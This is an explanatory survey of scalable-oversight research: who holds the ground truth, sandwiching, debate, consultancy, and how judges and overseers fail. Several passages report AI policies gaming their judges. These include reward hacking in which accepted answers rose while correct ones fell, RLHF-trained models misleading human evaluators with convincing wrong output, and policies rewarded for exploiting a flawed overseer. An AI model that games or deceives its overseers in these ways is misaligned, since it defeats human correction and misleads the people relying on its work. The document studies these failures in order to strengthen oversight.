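# Who Gets the Ground Truth in Oversight Training Setups

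## Who are the parties, and what can each of them be given?

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on how to supervise an AI model on tasks where the model is better than its supervisor. Developers now train a model by having people or other models rate its answers, then pushing it toward answers that rate well. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one, but when they can't, training rewards whatever looks good to them.

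Researchers have proposed several remedies. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. In critique training, a model learns to point out flaws in an answer. Reward modelling trains a model to predict the ratings a person would give. Weak-to-strong training fine-tunes a strong model on labels from a weaker one, in the hope that the student outperforms its teacher. To test any of these, an experimenter has to decide who knows the correct answers, and the result can depend on that decision as much as on the method.

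### The roles

Suppose a model writes a program to solve a programming problem, and a weaker model must say whether the program is correct. The first model is the policy, the model that someone is training or overseeing. The weaker model is the judge, which gives the verdict, though a person can also fill this role. Another model, the critic, might read the program first and point out a bug to the judge or the policy. The overseer is the judge together with whatever help it has, such as the critic, a place to run code, or a few programs with known verdicts. The distinction between judge and overseer matters because an overseer can be good even when its judge is poor.

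In debate, one model argues that the program is correct, another argues that it is not, and the judge reads both arguments. The usual baseline for debate is consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer without an opponent.

*Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes an experiment very close to this example. The judge can write tests and run them in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, but it cannot open the official tests or the reference solution. It then submits a verdict, a description of the suspected bug, and a small generator for an input that should make the program fail. An external checker runs the official tests only after the judge submits these. The experiment uses the results to reward the judge in training and to score it, but the judge never sees them while it works.

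### What the experimenter can hand out

Ground truth is the correct verdict on an answer. It can come from an answer key, a test suite, an expert, or the way the data was built. For example, someone who plants a bug in a working program knows the bug is there. A ground-truth label records the correct verdict on one answer. A reference answer is a known correct answer to one question, such as a worked solution. A judge that works without a reference answer is called a reference-free judge.

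Environment feedback is the result of an action, such as an error message, a failed test or a changed database record. Tools like a calculator or a sandbox let a party find things out for itself.

When judges evaluate programs, the lines between tools, feedback and ground truth blur. A judge that runs its own tests is using a tool and getting feedback from it, but if it runs the official tests, that feedback is the ground truth. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes an experiment by Guo and colleagues in which AI code reviewers received the official test results instead of unchecked evidence. Five of the six reviewers then rejected fewer acceptable patches, and two judged every patch correctly. Guo and colleagues meant this as an upper bound, and it would be nearly worthless as a measure of reviewing skill. A judge may also fail to use the ground truth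 it is given. In another experiment the same paper cites, simply telling two AI judges that all tests had passed had no significant effect on their verdicts.

A very small piece of the answer key can change a comparison between evaluators. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran AI customer-service agents through 2,160 simulated conversations and scored them in several ways. A judge that read the transcripts without the key repeated its own verdict 98.2% of the time, but agreed with the benchmark's scoring, which uses the full key, on only 56.2% of conversations. Im also tried a simple rule, with no AI model, that received one fact per task from the key: whether the task called for any change to the database. The rule caught all 11 forbidden changes that human annotators had confirmed in a sample of 120 conversations, and the judge passed every one. But the rule could hardly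 have missed them, since the definition of a forbidden change included the fact it had received. Im declines to rank evaluators with different access on one leaderboard, which seems right.

### How the truth gets in

Ground truth can enter an experiment as input, as a training signal or as a yardstick. When it is input, the judge sees it while judging, for example by reading a reference solution next to the program. When it is a training signal, it is used to update a model. For example, the judge gives a verdict without seeing the ground truth, and the training algorithm rewards the verdict if it matches the test suite. The judge must later work without ground truth. When it is a yardstick, only the experimenters have it, and they use it to score and select.

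Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) differ in how they use ground truth. In RLVR, the reward comes from an automatic check against ground truth. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes checkers, code executors or other external tools doing the scoring in place of people or learned reward models. In RLAIF, an AI judge supplies the reward, and if that judge is reference-free, ground truth need only be used to measure the results. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, had a full answer key for their mathematics problems but deliberately kept it out of their RLAIF and debate training, reasoning that anyone who had such labels in practice "would simply use them directly".

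Measuring results against ground truth matters because of reward hacking, which means scoring higher with the judge without doing the task better. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on grade-school mathematics, with rewards from judges that saw the problem and the solution but no reference answer. When the policy and judge both had 1.5 billion parameters, the share of the policy's answers that the judge accepted rose from 78% to 99% over 150 training steps, while the share that was actually correct fell from 61% to 43%. Someone who saw only the judge's scores would have thought the run was a success. When Wang rewarded the same policy from the answer key instead, its accuracy rose by about 5 points, so the training recipe did not cause the drop.

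*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) bases its design on this separation. It trains a policy against deliberately damaged checkers, while an exact checker separately scores every output. The gap between the policy's reward and its exact score is then visible at every step.

Automatic checks can also accept wrong answers. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that observations made during RLVR training are in general not enough to detect such errors, so extra audits of correctness are needed. Test suites can miss errors too, so *Beyond the Verdict* counts a valid input that breaks a program as proof of failure even when the official tests miss the bug. In Im's study, the benchmark's scoring matched human labels of task correctness only about 82% of the time. "Ground truth" in these experiments therefore means the best verdict available, which is sometimes wrong.

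An answer key used only to measure results can still shape the overseer, even if no model ever sees it. If the experimenter tries ten prompts for the judge and reports the one whose verdicts best match the key, the key has helped choose the prompt, and nobody could repeat that step on a task without a key. Choosing when to stop training raises the same problem because, as Kenton and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper, one cannot tell where accuracy peaked without labels.

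### Testing on tasks that have answers

Oversight methods are meant for tasks without an answer key, but researchers can test them only on tasks that have one, because otherwise they couldn't tell whether the method worked. The experimenter therefore always has the truth and must keep it from the parties. This also makes success weaker evidence than it looks. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) concede in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that methods which do well in such experiments may work only in domains where ground truth is available. An experiment with an answer key probably couldn't rule that out.

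The standard design for dealing with this is sandwiching, which comes from Cotra (2021), *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. The model is more capable at the task than one group of people and less capable than another. With medical advice, the first group would be laypeople and the second doctors. The laypeople try to get the model to give advice as good as the doctors would give, using any method except asking a doctor. The doctors then grade the result.

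The experiment depends on that exception. In the discussion under the post, Cotra endorsed a commenter's demand that the experts, and any data from them, be kept entirely out of training. Another commenter worried that, without such a rule, the laypeople could fine-tune the model on a corpus of expert medical advice. Ordinary supervised learning would then solve the problem, and the experiment would show nothing about oversight. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned the proposal into a formal design in which the experts appear only at the end.

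Much of the later work uses a cheaper version of this setup. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) replaces the experts with fixed labels and the laypeople with weak language models. The programming example has the same form, with the test suite in place of the experts and the weaker model in place of the laypeople. This version doesn't test whether people would behave as the weak models do.

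### Why the judge is weaker

In a sandwiching setup, the overseer has to be at a disadvantage to the policy. This can come from information asymmetry, where the policy has information hidden from the overseer, or from capability asymmetry, where the policy is better at the task given the same information. Kenton and colleagues used both in their 2024 study. For reading questions, the debaters had the article and the judge saw only the passages they quoted. For mathematics and logic, the debaters and the judge had the same material, but the judge was usually a weaker model.

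Hiding a text from the judge is easy and gives clean control over the knowledge gap, but Kenton and colleagues call the resulting limit on the judge artificial. They expect future AI systems to differ from people in reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge, and hiding an article doesn't reproduce all of those differences. It also makes methods harder to evaluate. A judge who has read some of the text will tend to beat a judge who has read none, so a method may look good merely because it delivers information. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues call this the weak baseline problem and think it also affects comparisons without hidden texts, though less obviously.

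A capability gap is closer to the real worry but harder to measure. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave the debater model no privileged access to the answers. They instead chose one that outscored the judge models on public benchmarks, which they describe as a limited measure of the gap. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues gave a calculator to the arguing model but not to the judge, and count this as a separate dimension of asymmetry. It is probably closer to a capability gap, since a calculator reveals nothing that the judge could not in principle work out.

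### How much of the gap a method closes

Raw accuracy is hard to compare across tasks, so many studies report the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is performance without the method, and the ceiling is performance after training on ground truth. If the weak judge alone assesses 60% of programs correctly, a judge trained on the official test results gets 80% right, and the weak judge with a critic's help gets 70% right, then the PGR is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 50%. A PGR of 0% means the method added nothing, and 100% means it did as well as training on ground truth.

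The choice of floor is a problem because it changes the figure. If the experimenter uses coin-flipping, at 50%, instead of the judge's unaided score, the same result gives (70 − 50) / (80 − 50), or 67%, even though the overseer hasn't changed.

Published studies choose different floors. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), which defined PGR in this form, uses the weak supervisor's own performance. The 2026 debate-training study by Kenton and colleagues uses the peak accuracy of a policy trained against the judge with no critic. That floor was 72.6%, debate reached 74.7%, and RLVR set the ceiling at 77.3%, which gives a PGR of 45%. The judge model got 66.7% when it tried to solve the problems itself. With that as the floor, debate would have a PGR of about 76%, and training without a critic would already have one of 56%. The stricter, no-critic floor is more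 informative here because it isolates what the critic added. But it leaves under 5 points between floor and ceiling, so one point of accuracy moves the PGR by about 21 points.

### Generalisation and leaks

An overseer generalises if its verdicts stay accurate on cases it had no labels for. These cases can differ from the labelled ones in at least three ways. The tasks may be new, such as database queries after training on sorting algorithms. They may be harder, such as long programs when all the labelled ones were short. Or the tasks may stay the same while the policy trains against the overseer, which keeps pushing the policy toward outputs the overseer wrongly accepts.

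A judge's good performance on a fixed set of answers is weak evidence about that last case. The strongest judge in Wang's main experiments, with 7 billion parameters, began with a false-positive rate of 22%, meaning it accepted 22% of the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's wrong answers. The rate had reached 54% by the last third of a 150-step run. Only the policy had changed, since the judge was frozen throughout and the problems were of the same kind.

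A judge's high accuracy may also be due to the policy. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine a judge that believes whatever the policy tells it. When they let one model choose which answer to argue for on a sample of grade-school mathematics problems, it chose the correct one over 90% of the time. The gullible judge would have been just as accurate without providing any oversight.

A leak is a way for a party to get information about the correct answer that it would not have in the situation the experiment models. In the programming example, the official tests might be in a folder that the judge can open from its sandbox. The problem might come from a public contest whose solutions were in the judge's training data. Or the incorrect programs might all be shorter than the correct ones because of how they were generated, so the judge could do well by counting lines.

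A judge's prior knowledge is the hardest information for experimenters to withhold, so some measure it instead. Carro and colleagues asked their judges for an answer before any debate. One judge, GPT-5.2, was right 84.9% of the time before the debates and 90.4% after them. Without the first measurement, the full 90.4% would have been attributed to debate.

Whether something is a leak depends on the intended use. A company that will always have a test suite leaks nothing by showing the test results to its judge. If the experiment stands for a future in which nobody can write adequate tests, the same results spoil it. So the first thing to establish about any oversight experiment is who held what, and a small grid is enough to record it:

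| Party | Ground truth (input, training signal, yardstick or none) | Environment feedback | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | | | |
| Critic | | | |
| Judge | | | |
| Experimenter | | | |

In *Beyond the Verdict*, the judge gets a training signal, the results of its own tests and a sandbox. The experimenter gets a yardstick and the official test results. There is no critic, because the judge works alone.

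## Do human overseers add anything when only experts hold the answers?

A sandwiching experiment can show whether people who lack the answers improve on the model they oversee. Bowman and colleagues ran the first one in 2022, and their participants beat the model by about 10 percentage points. Later experiments have mostly found smaller gains or none. When a model trains on a stand-in for human approval, people can get worse at judging it.

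| Experiment | The model had | The judge had | Use of ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions and timed reading | Question; story for the reading task | Chat with the model; story for 5 minutes | Yardstick; judge saw each answer afterwards |
| Law, surgery and Lojban, by chat | Question | Chat with the model | Yardstick |
| Same subjects, with research | Question | Model's answer; 20 minutes of web research | Yardstick |
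| Fact-checking | Web search | Web search, sometimes the AI's evidence | Yardstick; helped choose which cases people judged |
| Mixed tasks | Question | Question, sometimes AI suggestions | Yardstick; set the routing rule on separate questions |
| Training on imitated approval | Shortened story, or programming problem | Story for 3 minutes, or 10 minutes with own tests | Yardstick; two official tests per program as training signal |
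| Word game | Word list | Deliberately flawed checks | Yardstick; also a training signal in the stress test |

### People who can talk to the model

Bowman and colleagues used two multiple-choice tasks with four options per question. MMLU consists of exam questions, many of which need specialist knowledge. QuALITY consists of questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which participants couldn't read in full within the five-minute limit. Participants could question a 52-billion-parameter chat model however they liked and restart the conversation when they distrusted it.

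| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

These averages cover only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues removed the best member of each five-person group because that person, unaided, outscored the model. This keeps the remaining participants below the model, as sandwiching requires, but it also removes the people the model was least likely to help.

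Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, a leak that could teach them when to trust the model. It probably had little effect, since accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work, although this comparison would miss anything people learned in the first few questions. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) divides the roles more strictly. A non-expert steers the model toward a finished document, and an expert only scores how well the document matches what the user wanted.

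### Answering when you know, deferring when you don't

Bowman and colleagues suspected that cross-examining the model had helped. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reexamined the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias* and found a pattern that doesn't fit this well. On MMLU, participants took an average of 4.5 turns on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong, and they did best when they didn't talk to the model at all. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered on their own when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. The transcripts can't settle this, since hard questions probably cause both long conversations and mistakes.

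A person can raise the score without any oversight by answering the questions they know and accepting the model's answers on the rest. If they know 30% of the answers, and the model's accuracy is *m* both on those questions and on the rest, the pair's accuracy is 0.3 + 0.7*m*, which beats the model by 0.3(1 − *m*). The last column below assumes that the person is right on only 95% of the answers they think they know.

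| Model alone | Person with model | Gain | Gain if the person is 95% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | +12 points | +10.5 points |
| 90% | 93% | +3 points | +1.5 points |
| 99% | 99.3% | +0.3 points | −1.2 points |

In all of these cases, the gain comes from model errors that the person's own knowledge happens to correct, and the person never examines an argument. A better model makes fewer of these errors, so the gain shrinks. In practice it would probably vanish sooner, because models tend to learn common knowledge before specialist knowledge.

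A rough calculation suggests that deferring to the model whenever participants didn't know the answer could explain the whole MMLU result. If participants either knew an answer or guessed among four options, their unaided score of 57.2% means they knew about 43% of the answers. The model also scored 57.2% when asked directly, so deferring to it on the remaining questions would give about 76%, close to the 75.4% participants scored. The match is partly luck, since people and models tend to find the same questions easy.

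Prior knowledge doesn't explain the results on QuALITY, because nobody knew the stories beforehand. Recchia and colleagues found no relationship between conversation length and accuracy on that task. Participants reported asking the model for quotations and then searching the story for them. So QuALITY, where people could check the model's claims against a text, provides the better evidence of real oversight.

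### Harder questions and more time

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that few laypeople could answer, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Each question had two options, and the model's own answers were right 75% of the time.

In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each after chatting with GPT-3.5. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both options, which amounts to a one-turn debate. People who only chatted scored 69%, significantly below the model's 75%. Those who also read the arguments scored 73%, not significantly different from the model.

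*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the paper, also examines the 72 conversations in which the person ended up right although the model's original answer was wrong. In 20, the model had simply given the right answer this time. In 40, the person caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer from its replies, or both. So some participants did oversee the model. But the overall scores imply that participants also got roughly 100 questions wrong that the model had originally answered correctly, which more than cancelled the benefit.

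The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers judged GPT-4's answers to 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of web research per question, or some 16 hours per person. They knew that the model was usually right. Half of them also got a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. This group scored 73% and the other group 74%, so neither beat the 75% they would have got by accepting every answer. The experiment could reliably detect only an improvement of about 8% or more, so it doesn't rule out a small benefit from the list.

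Doing research also made participants more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Many who found no contrary evidence took that as support for the answer. One wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." The list was of limited help here. In the cases where GPT-4 was wrong, domain experts thought only 39% of the list's questions would lead a layperson toward the right answer. Recchia and colleagues say their results reveal little about scalable oversight beyond these simple methods. The results do show that time and a search engine aren't enough when people don't know what to look for.

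### Sending people only the doubtful cases

People could still be useful if they judged only the cases where the AI was unsure. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI judge with web search assessed 87.7% of them correctly, against 80.6% for a majority vote of human raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Letting people decide those cases raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

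Accuracy reached 91.3% when people also saw the search results and quotations the AI had found. Adding the AI's verdict along with its reasoning or confidence made people less accurate on cases where the AI was wrong. In a later round, unaided raters improved from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the evidence no longer helped. Practice may therefore explain some of the rise to 91.3%, since those ratings came after the unaided ones.

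Jain and colleagues also used the answer key to build this overseer, picking a confidence cut-off from among those that worked best on the same 1,918 sentences. A range of cut-offs beat the AI alone, so the choice probably didn't create the effect, but it may have made it look larger.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, set their cut-offs on separate questions and found almost no gain from adding lay raters. Across tasks from graduate-level science to spotting deception, GPT-5-mini scored 68.9% alone and 69.3% when lay raters took some of the cases. The study was far too small to distinguish that difference from zero.

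People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of items, so a perfect rule for choosing between their answers would have raised accuracy nearly 9 points above the AI's alone. The AI's confidence was a poor predictor of which items these were, and on the deception tasks it was no better than chance. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers helped significantly only where the AI was already right, but an overseer needs help where the AI is wrong.

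### When human approval becomes the training signal

In all of these experiments the model stayed fixed. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people's ratings shape the model, usually through a reward model. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied how this affects people's ability to judge the model's output.

In Wen and colleagues' study, the policy chose between two answers to each QuALITY question and argued for its choice. Evaluators could read the story and had three minutes. On programming problems, they had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. Training used stand-ins for the evaluators. For QuALITY, Wen and colleagues tried one reward model trained on human ratings of arguments about the stories and another trained on general chatbot preferences. For programming, they rewarded the policy for passing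 the two easiest official tests, because evaluators in a pilot had mostly written a few simple tests.

| Training reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | False-positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, ratings of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

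Evaluators approved the policies' output more often after training, even though its accuracy barely changed. In the first row, evaluators ended up less accurate than chance. In programming, wrong programs from the trained policy could pass every test an evaluator wrote, while those from the original policy typically failed the first. When Wen and colleagues trained on the true reward instead, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often.

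The QuALITY results now look much weaker. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the reward models were never given the story. The policy was given so little of it during training that about 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models had no basis for scoring whether its answers were correct.

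Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general preferences, using a newer model, full stories for both sides and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign of reward hacking. When they withheld the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and the reward hacking did not return. So the missing stories explain why the policy learned so little, but they can't be the only cause of the hacking.

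In a forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues reply that they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model because people short of time can't check long texts either. But their own evaluators did have the story, so the reward model had less access than the people it stood in for. The experiment shows that a policy trained against a judge without the story can fool people who have it. It is much weaker evidence about RLHF with a properly informed judge.

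The programming result is more reliable. The policy's input cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect. They did not repeat the human evaluations for either task. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) also supports the general worry. In that study, RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating by 48%, to over 80%, while empty rhetoric, misleading half-truths, weasel words and unverified claims became more common on a marketplace benchmark.

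### Rewarding the policy for exploiting the overseer

A successful oversight experiment may only mean that the policy didn't happen to find the overseer's weakness. A 2025 proposal trains the policy to look for it by giving extra reward when the policy scores well with a flawed overseer and badly with a reference overseer that lacks the flaw. When the two overseers agree, the reward doesn't change.

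The test case is a simplified version of the party game Codenames. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter language model, gives a one-word clue for a list of six good and four bad words. A fixed program picks words in order of their similarity to the clue and stops at the first bad one. The true score is the number of good words it picks.

The overseers are also programs. A negligent overseer ignores two of the bad words, so it overrates many clues. In consultancy, the policy lists its target words, and the overseer only checks whether the guesser will reach them. In the critique version, a second model also points out bad words that the guesser would pick first. The table gives true scores with the negligent overseer. In the last column, a search program replaces the trained policy and picks the clue with the highest reward from several random ones.

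| Overseer's help | Trained, no incentive | Trained, with incentive | Search, with incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.78 | 1.73 | 1.12 |
| Consultancy | 2.70 | 2.35 | 1.09 |
| Critic | 2.95 | 2.87 | 3.07 |

When the overseer had no help, the true score fell by more than a third under the incentive, while the overseer's estimate fell only from 4.22 to 4.00. Consultancy looked fairly robust against the trained policy but failed badly against the search program. Training had mostly missed an exploit that was already available, so even this stress test can make an overseer look safer than it is.

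The critic's success depends a lot on the game. The critic looks for bad words so that the overseer doesn't have to, and this is the task the negligent overseer does poorly. A critic in this game also can't mislead by objecting too strongly, because the best possible objection names the bad word that actually ends the round. In open-ended tasks, a critic might talk a judge out of a correct answer. The method also needs a reference overseer during training, so researchers can use it only where they already have something close to ground truth.

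Neither form of help fixed an overseer that underestimated how similar two of the bad words were to the clue. With a critic and the incentive, the true score under this overseer was 2.40 for the trained policy and 1.16 for the search program. Of the simulated flaws, this one is closest to the confirmation bias that Recchia and colleagues observed, where people had relevant evidence but gave it the wrong weight.

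## Does debate help when only the debaters have read the text?

The people who spent 20 minutes researching each of GPT-4's answers often didn't know what to look for. Debate adds an opponent who does know and has an incentive to show them. When only the debaters have read the source, judges do much better with a debate than with no help. In the best-known experiment, accuracy reached 76% with a model as judge and 88% with human judges. But much of the gain seems to come from the passages that debaters quote, not from the arguments around them.

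| Experiment | Debaters had | Judge had | Use of ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Whole image | 4 or 6 pixels | Yardstick; training signal for the judge beforehand |
| One written turn | Story | Story for 90 seconds, extracts, arguments | Yardstick; judge saw each result afterwards |
| Two written turns | Story | Story for up to 5 minutes, extracts, arguments | Yardstick; helped choose the judges |
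| Live human debaters | Story | Arguments, verified quotations | Yardstick; judge saw each answer afterwards |
| Model debaters | Story | Arguments, verified quotations | Yardstick; no feedback to human judges after initial training |
| Model debaters trained to win | Story | Arguments, verified quotations | Yardstick; judge trained on human verdicts |

### How debate is supposed to work

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training models with a zero-sum debate game. Two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a judge picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues left for experiments to test.

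Debate clearly helps in some cases. Suppose a debater says how many prime numbers there are below a billion. The judge can't count them, but the debater must also give a figure for each half of the range, and if the total is wrong, so is at least one of those figures. The opponent picks a half with a wrong figure, the debater splits it again, and after about 30 steps they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect debaters, a judge limited to quick computations can settle any problem in PSPACE this way. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who checks one model's answer without an opponent can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check.

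Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate, so Irving and colleagues gave the debaters more information than the judge, rather than more ability. Two programs saw a handwritten digit and argued for different labels by taking turns revealing six pixels to the judge, an image classifier. The classifier identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels. In the debates, the honest program won 88.9% of the time if the dishonest one had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4% if it didn't.

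Irving and colleagues trained the judge, a classifier, on labelled digits before the game and then froze it. They warn that training the judge and debaters together would be a particularly bad test, because it would assume knowledge of the truth during the game.

### Quotations the judge can trust

Later experiments replaced the image with a story from QuALITY, the reading dataset that Bowman and colleagues also used. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) had people write QuALITY's questions after reading the whole text, and readers in a hurry could answer only about half of them. Most debate experiments use a harder subset of questions, which most people got wrong when they had 45 seconds and everyone got right when they had unlimited time.

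The judge sees two possible answers, and each debater argues for one. In the original game, debaters pick their own answers and may both be wrong. Here the experimenters use the answer key to guarantee that one side is right, which nobody could do on a question without a key.

Irving and colleagues had already pointed out that debate fails if debaters can fake the material they reveal. A pixel is hard to fake, but a debater could easily invent a line from a story the judge hasn't read. The experimenters therefore added a tool that compares each quotation with the text and marks exact matches as verified. The judge can then be sure that a verified quotation appears in the story, but not that the answer it supports is correct.

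A genuine quotation can support a false conclusion. In one question about an alien ship, the right answer was that the ship wanted to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer replaced the masters with bounty hunters. Both sides quoted the same line, in which the ship worries that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The writer defending the wrong answer argued that the masters were probably bounty hunters.

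### People debating people

That example comes from *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), in which Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues paid writers to argue for each answer in up to 500 characters and pick up to three short extracts. The 194 judges had 90 seconds with the story and learned immediately whether they had answered correctly. The extracts made them more accurate, but adding the arguments didn't improve their accuracy further.

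The arguments in that study didn't respond to each other, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). They kept the better half of 32 judges from a pilot and gave them up to five minutes per judgement. Judges chose correctly 74.8% of the time with the story and extracts, and 72.2% after also reading both rounds of argument. The difference was not significant.

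In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) gave judges no direct access to the story. Judges could question the debaters and continue for as many rounds as they liked, with a small score penalty. Most of the debaters came from New York University's debate team. Judges chose correctly in 84% of debates, compared with 74% in consultancy, where the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. Debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, or just under 1,000 characters.

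Consultants quoted slightly more per round than the two debaters combined. But in 52% of the consultancy mistakes, the judge failed to get a dishonest consultant to reveal the key evidence, which an opposing debater would have had a strong incentive to quote.

Michael and colleagues showed judges the correct answer after every session so that they could improve, and acknowledge that such feedback may not exist in real use. Even with that help, judges were often too confident. The scoring rule was

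score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the probability the judge gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge extended the session. A judge who said "50%" and stopped immediately would score −1. The average was −0.89 for human debates and −1.24 for human consultancies, so consultancy left judges worse off on this measure than admitting ignorance.

GPT-4 was a poor substitute for the human debaters. With GPT-4 arguing, judges were 78% accurate in debate and 80% in consultancy. It quoted less than half as much as people did and often repeated itself. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were more accurate when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%).

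### Models debating models

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) improved model debates in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model that hadn't seen the story picked the most persuasive one. After three rounds, a model or a person gave the verdict.

| | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 48% | 60% |
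| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| Judge reads the story | 92.5% | 89% (published estimate) |

The human judges had practised beforehand but got no feedback after their initial training. Khan and colleagues also cut the group from 30 to 21 without using the answer key, selecting judges by how well they agreed with each other and the quality of their explanations. This makes the result more relevant to tasks without labels than the 84% from the earlier human debates.

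GPT-4-Turbo was both the debater and the best model judge, so the judge's only disadvantage was that it hadn't read the story, and the experiment doesn't test a gap in ability. The stories are public-domain science fiction and may well be in the models' training data. The model judge scored no better than chance without help, so it couldn't answer from the question alone. But a quotation could still have helped it recall the story, and the no-help baseline wouldn't detect that.

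Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate as debaters got better at winning, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. This was their most hopeful finding, because if it held for much stronger models, developers could train debaters to win without any labels and expect better verdicts. The models tested are all several generations old now, so the trend matters more than the scores.

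### A consultant who is wrong half the time

Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which a model has learned to sound right whether or not it is. The consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, so guessing gives the judge 50% accuracy, the same as in debate. This makes the two methods easier to compare, but it also makes consultancy easy to beat.

Let *c* be the share of correct consultants that the judge believes, and *w* the share of incorrect ones. Then

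accuracy = (*c* + 1 − *w*) / 2

The gullible judge that Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagined, with *c* = *w* = 1, scores only 50% here, even if the model would usually have chosen the right answer. The 50/50 rule is a reasonable stress test because it stops a judge from scoring well just by trusting an honest model, but it can't show how much debate would add to ordinary practice. Kenton and colleagues, who used the same rule in 2024, also say consultancy is probably a weak baseline.

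The problem is serious in Khan and colleagues' results for model judges. Their judge agreed with the strongest consultants over 90% of the time, according to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024). At a 90% rate, *w* must be at least 0.8 even when *c* is 1, so accuracy can't exceed 60%. More persuasive consultants were therefore almost bound to lower accuracy. In a debate, a judge's readiness to agree matters less because both answers have an advocate.

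### Training models to win

To fix this, Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts from the two earlier studies, so that it no longer tended to side with the consultant, and then did not train it further. They also added two fairer versions of consultancy that cover both answers.

The debaters were copies of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. After learning from earlier transcripts, the model debated itself, writing two versions of each speech. Training then favoured the version that left the judge more confident in the model's side. This step didn't use the correct answers, though a little ground truth had reached the judge indirectly, because some of the people it imitated had learned from seeing those answers.

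Training the debaters raised judge accuracy by about 4 percentage points on 433 new questions. Training the consultants produced no clear improvement. The table gives averages over all stages of training.

| What the judge saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| Both consultants' speeches together | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

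Debate beat ordinary consultancy by 9 points, but 7 of those came from covering both answers and letting the judge compare them. Refutation can account for at most the other 2 points, and some of that may be due to differences in how debaters and consultants were trained. One-turn debates, in which neither debater could reply, were as useful to the judge as two-turn debates.

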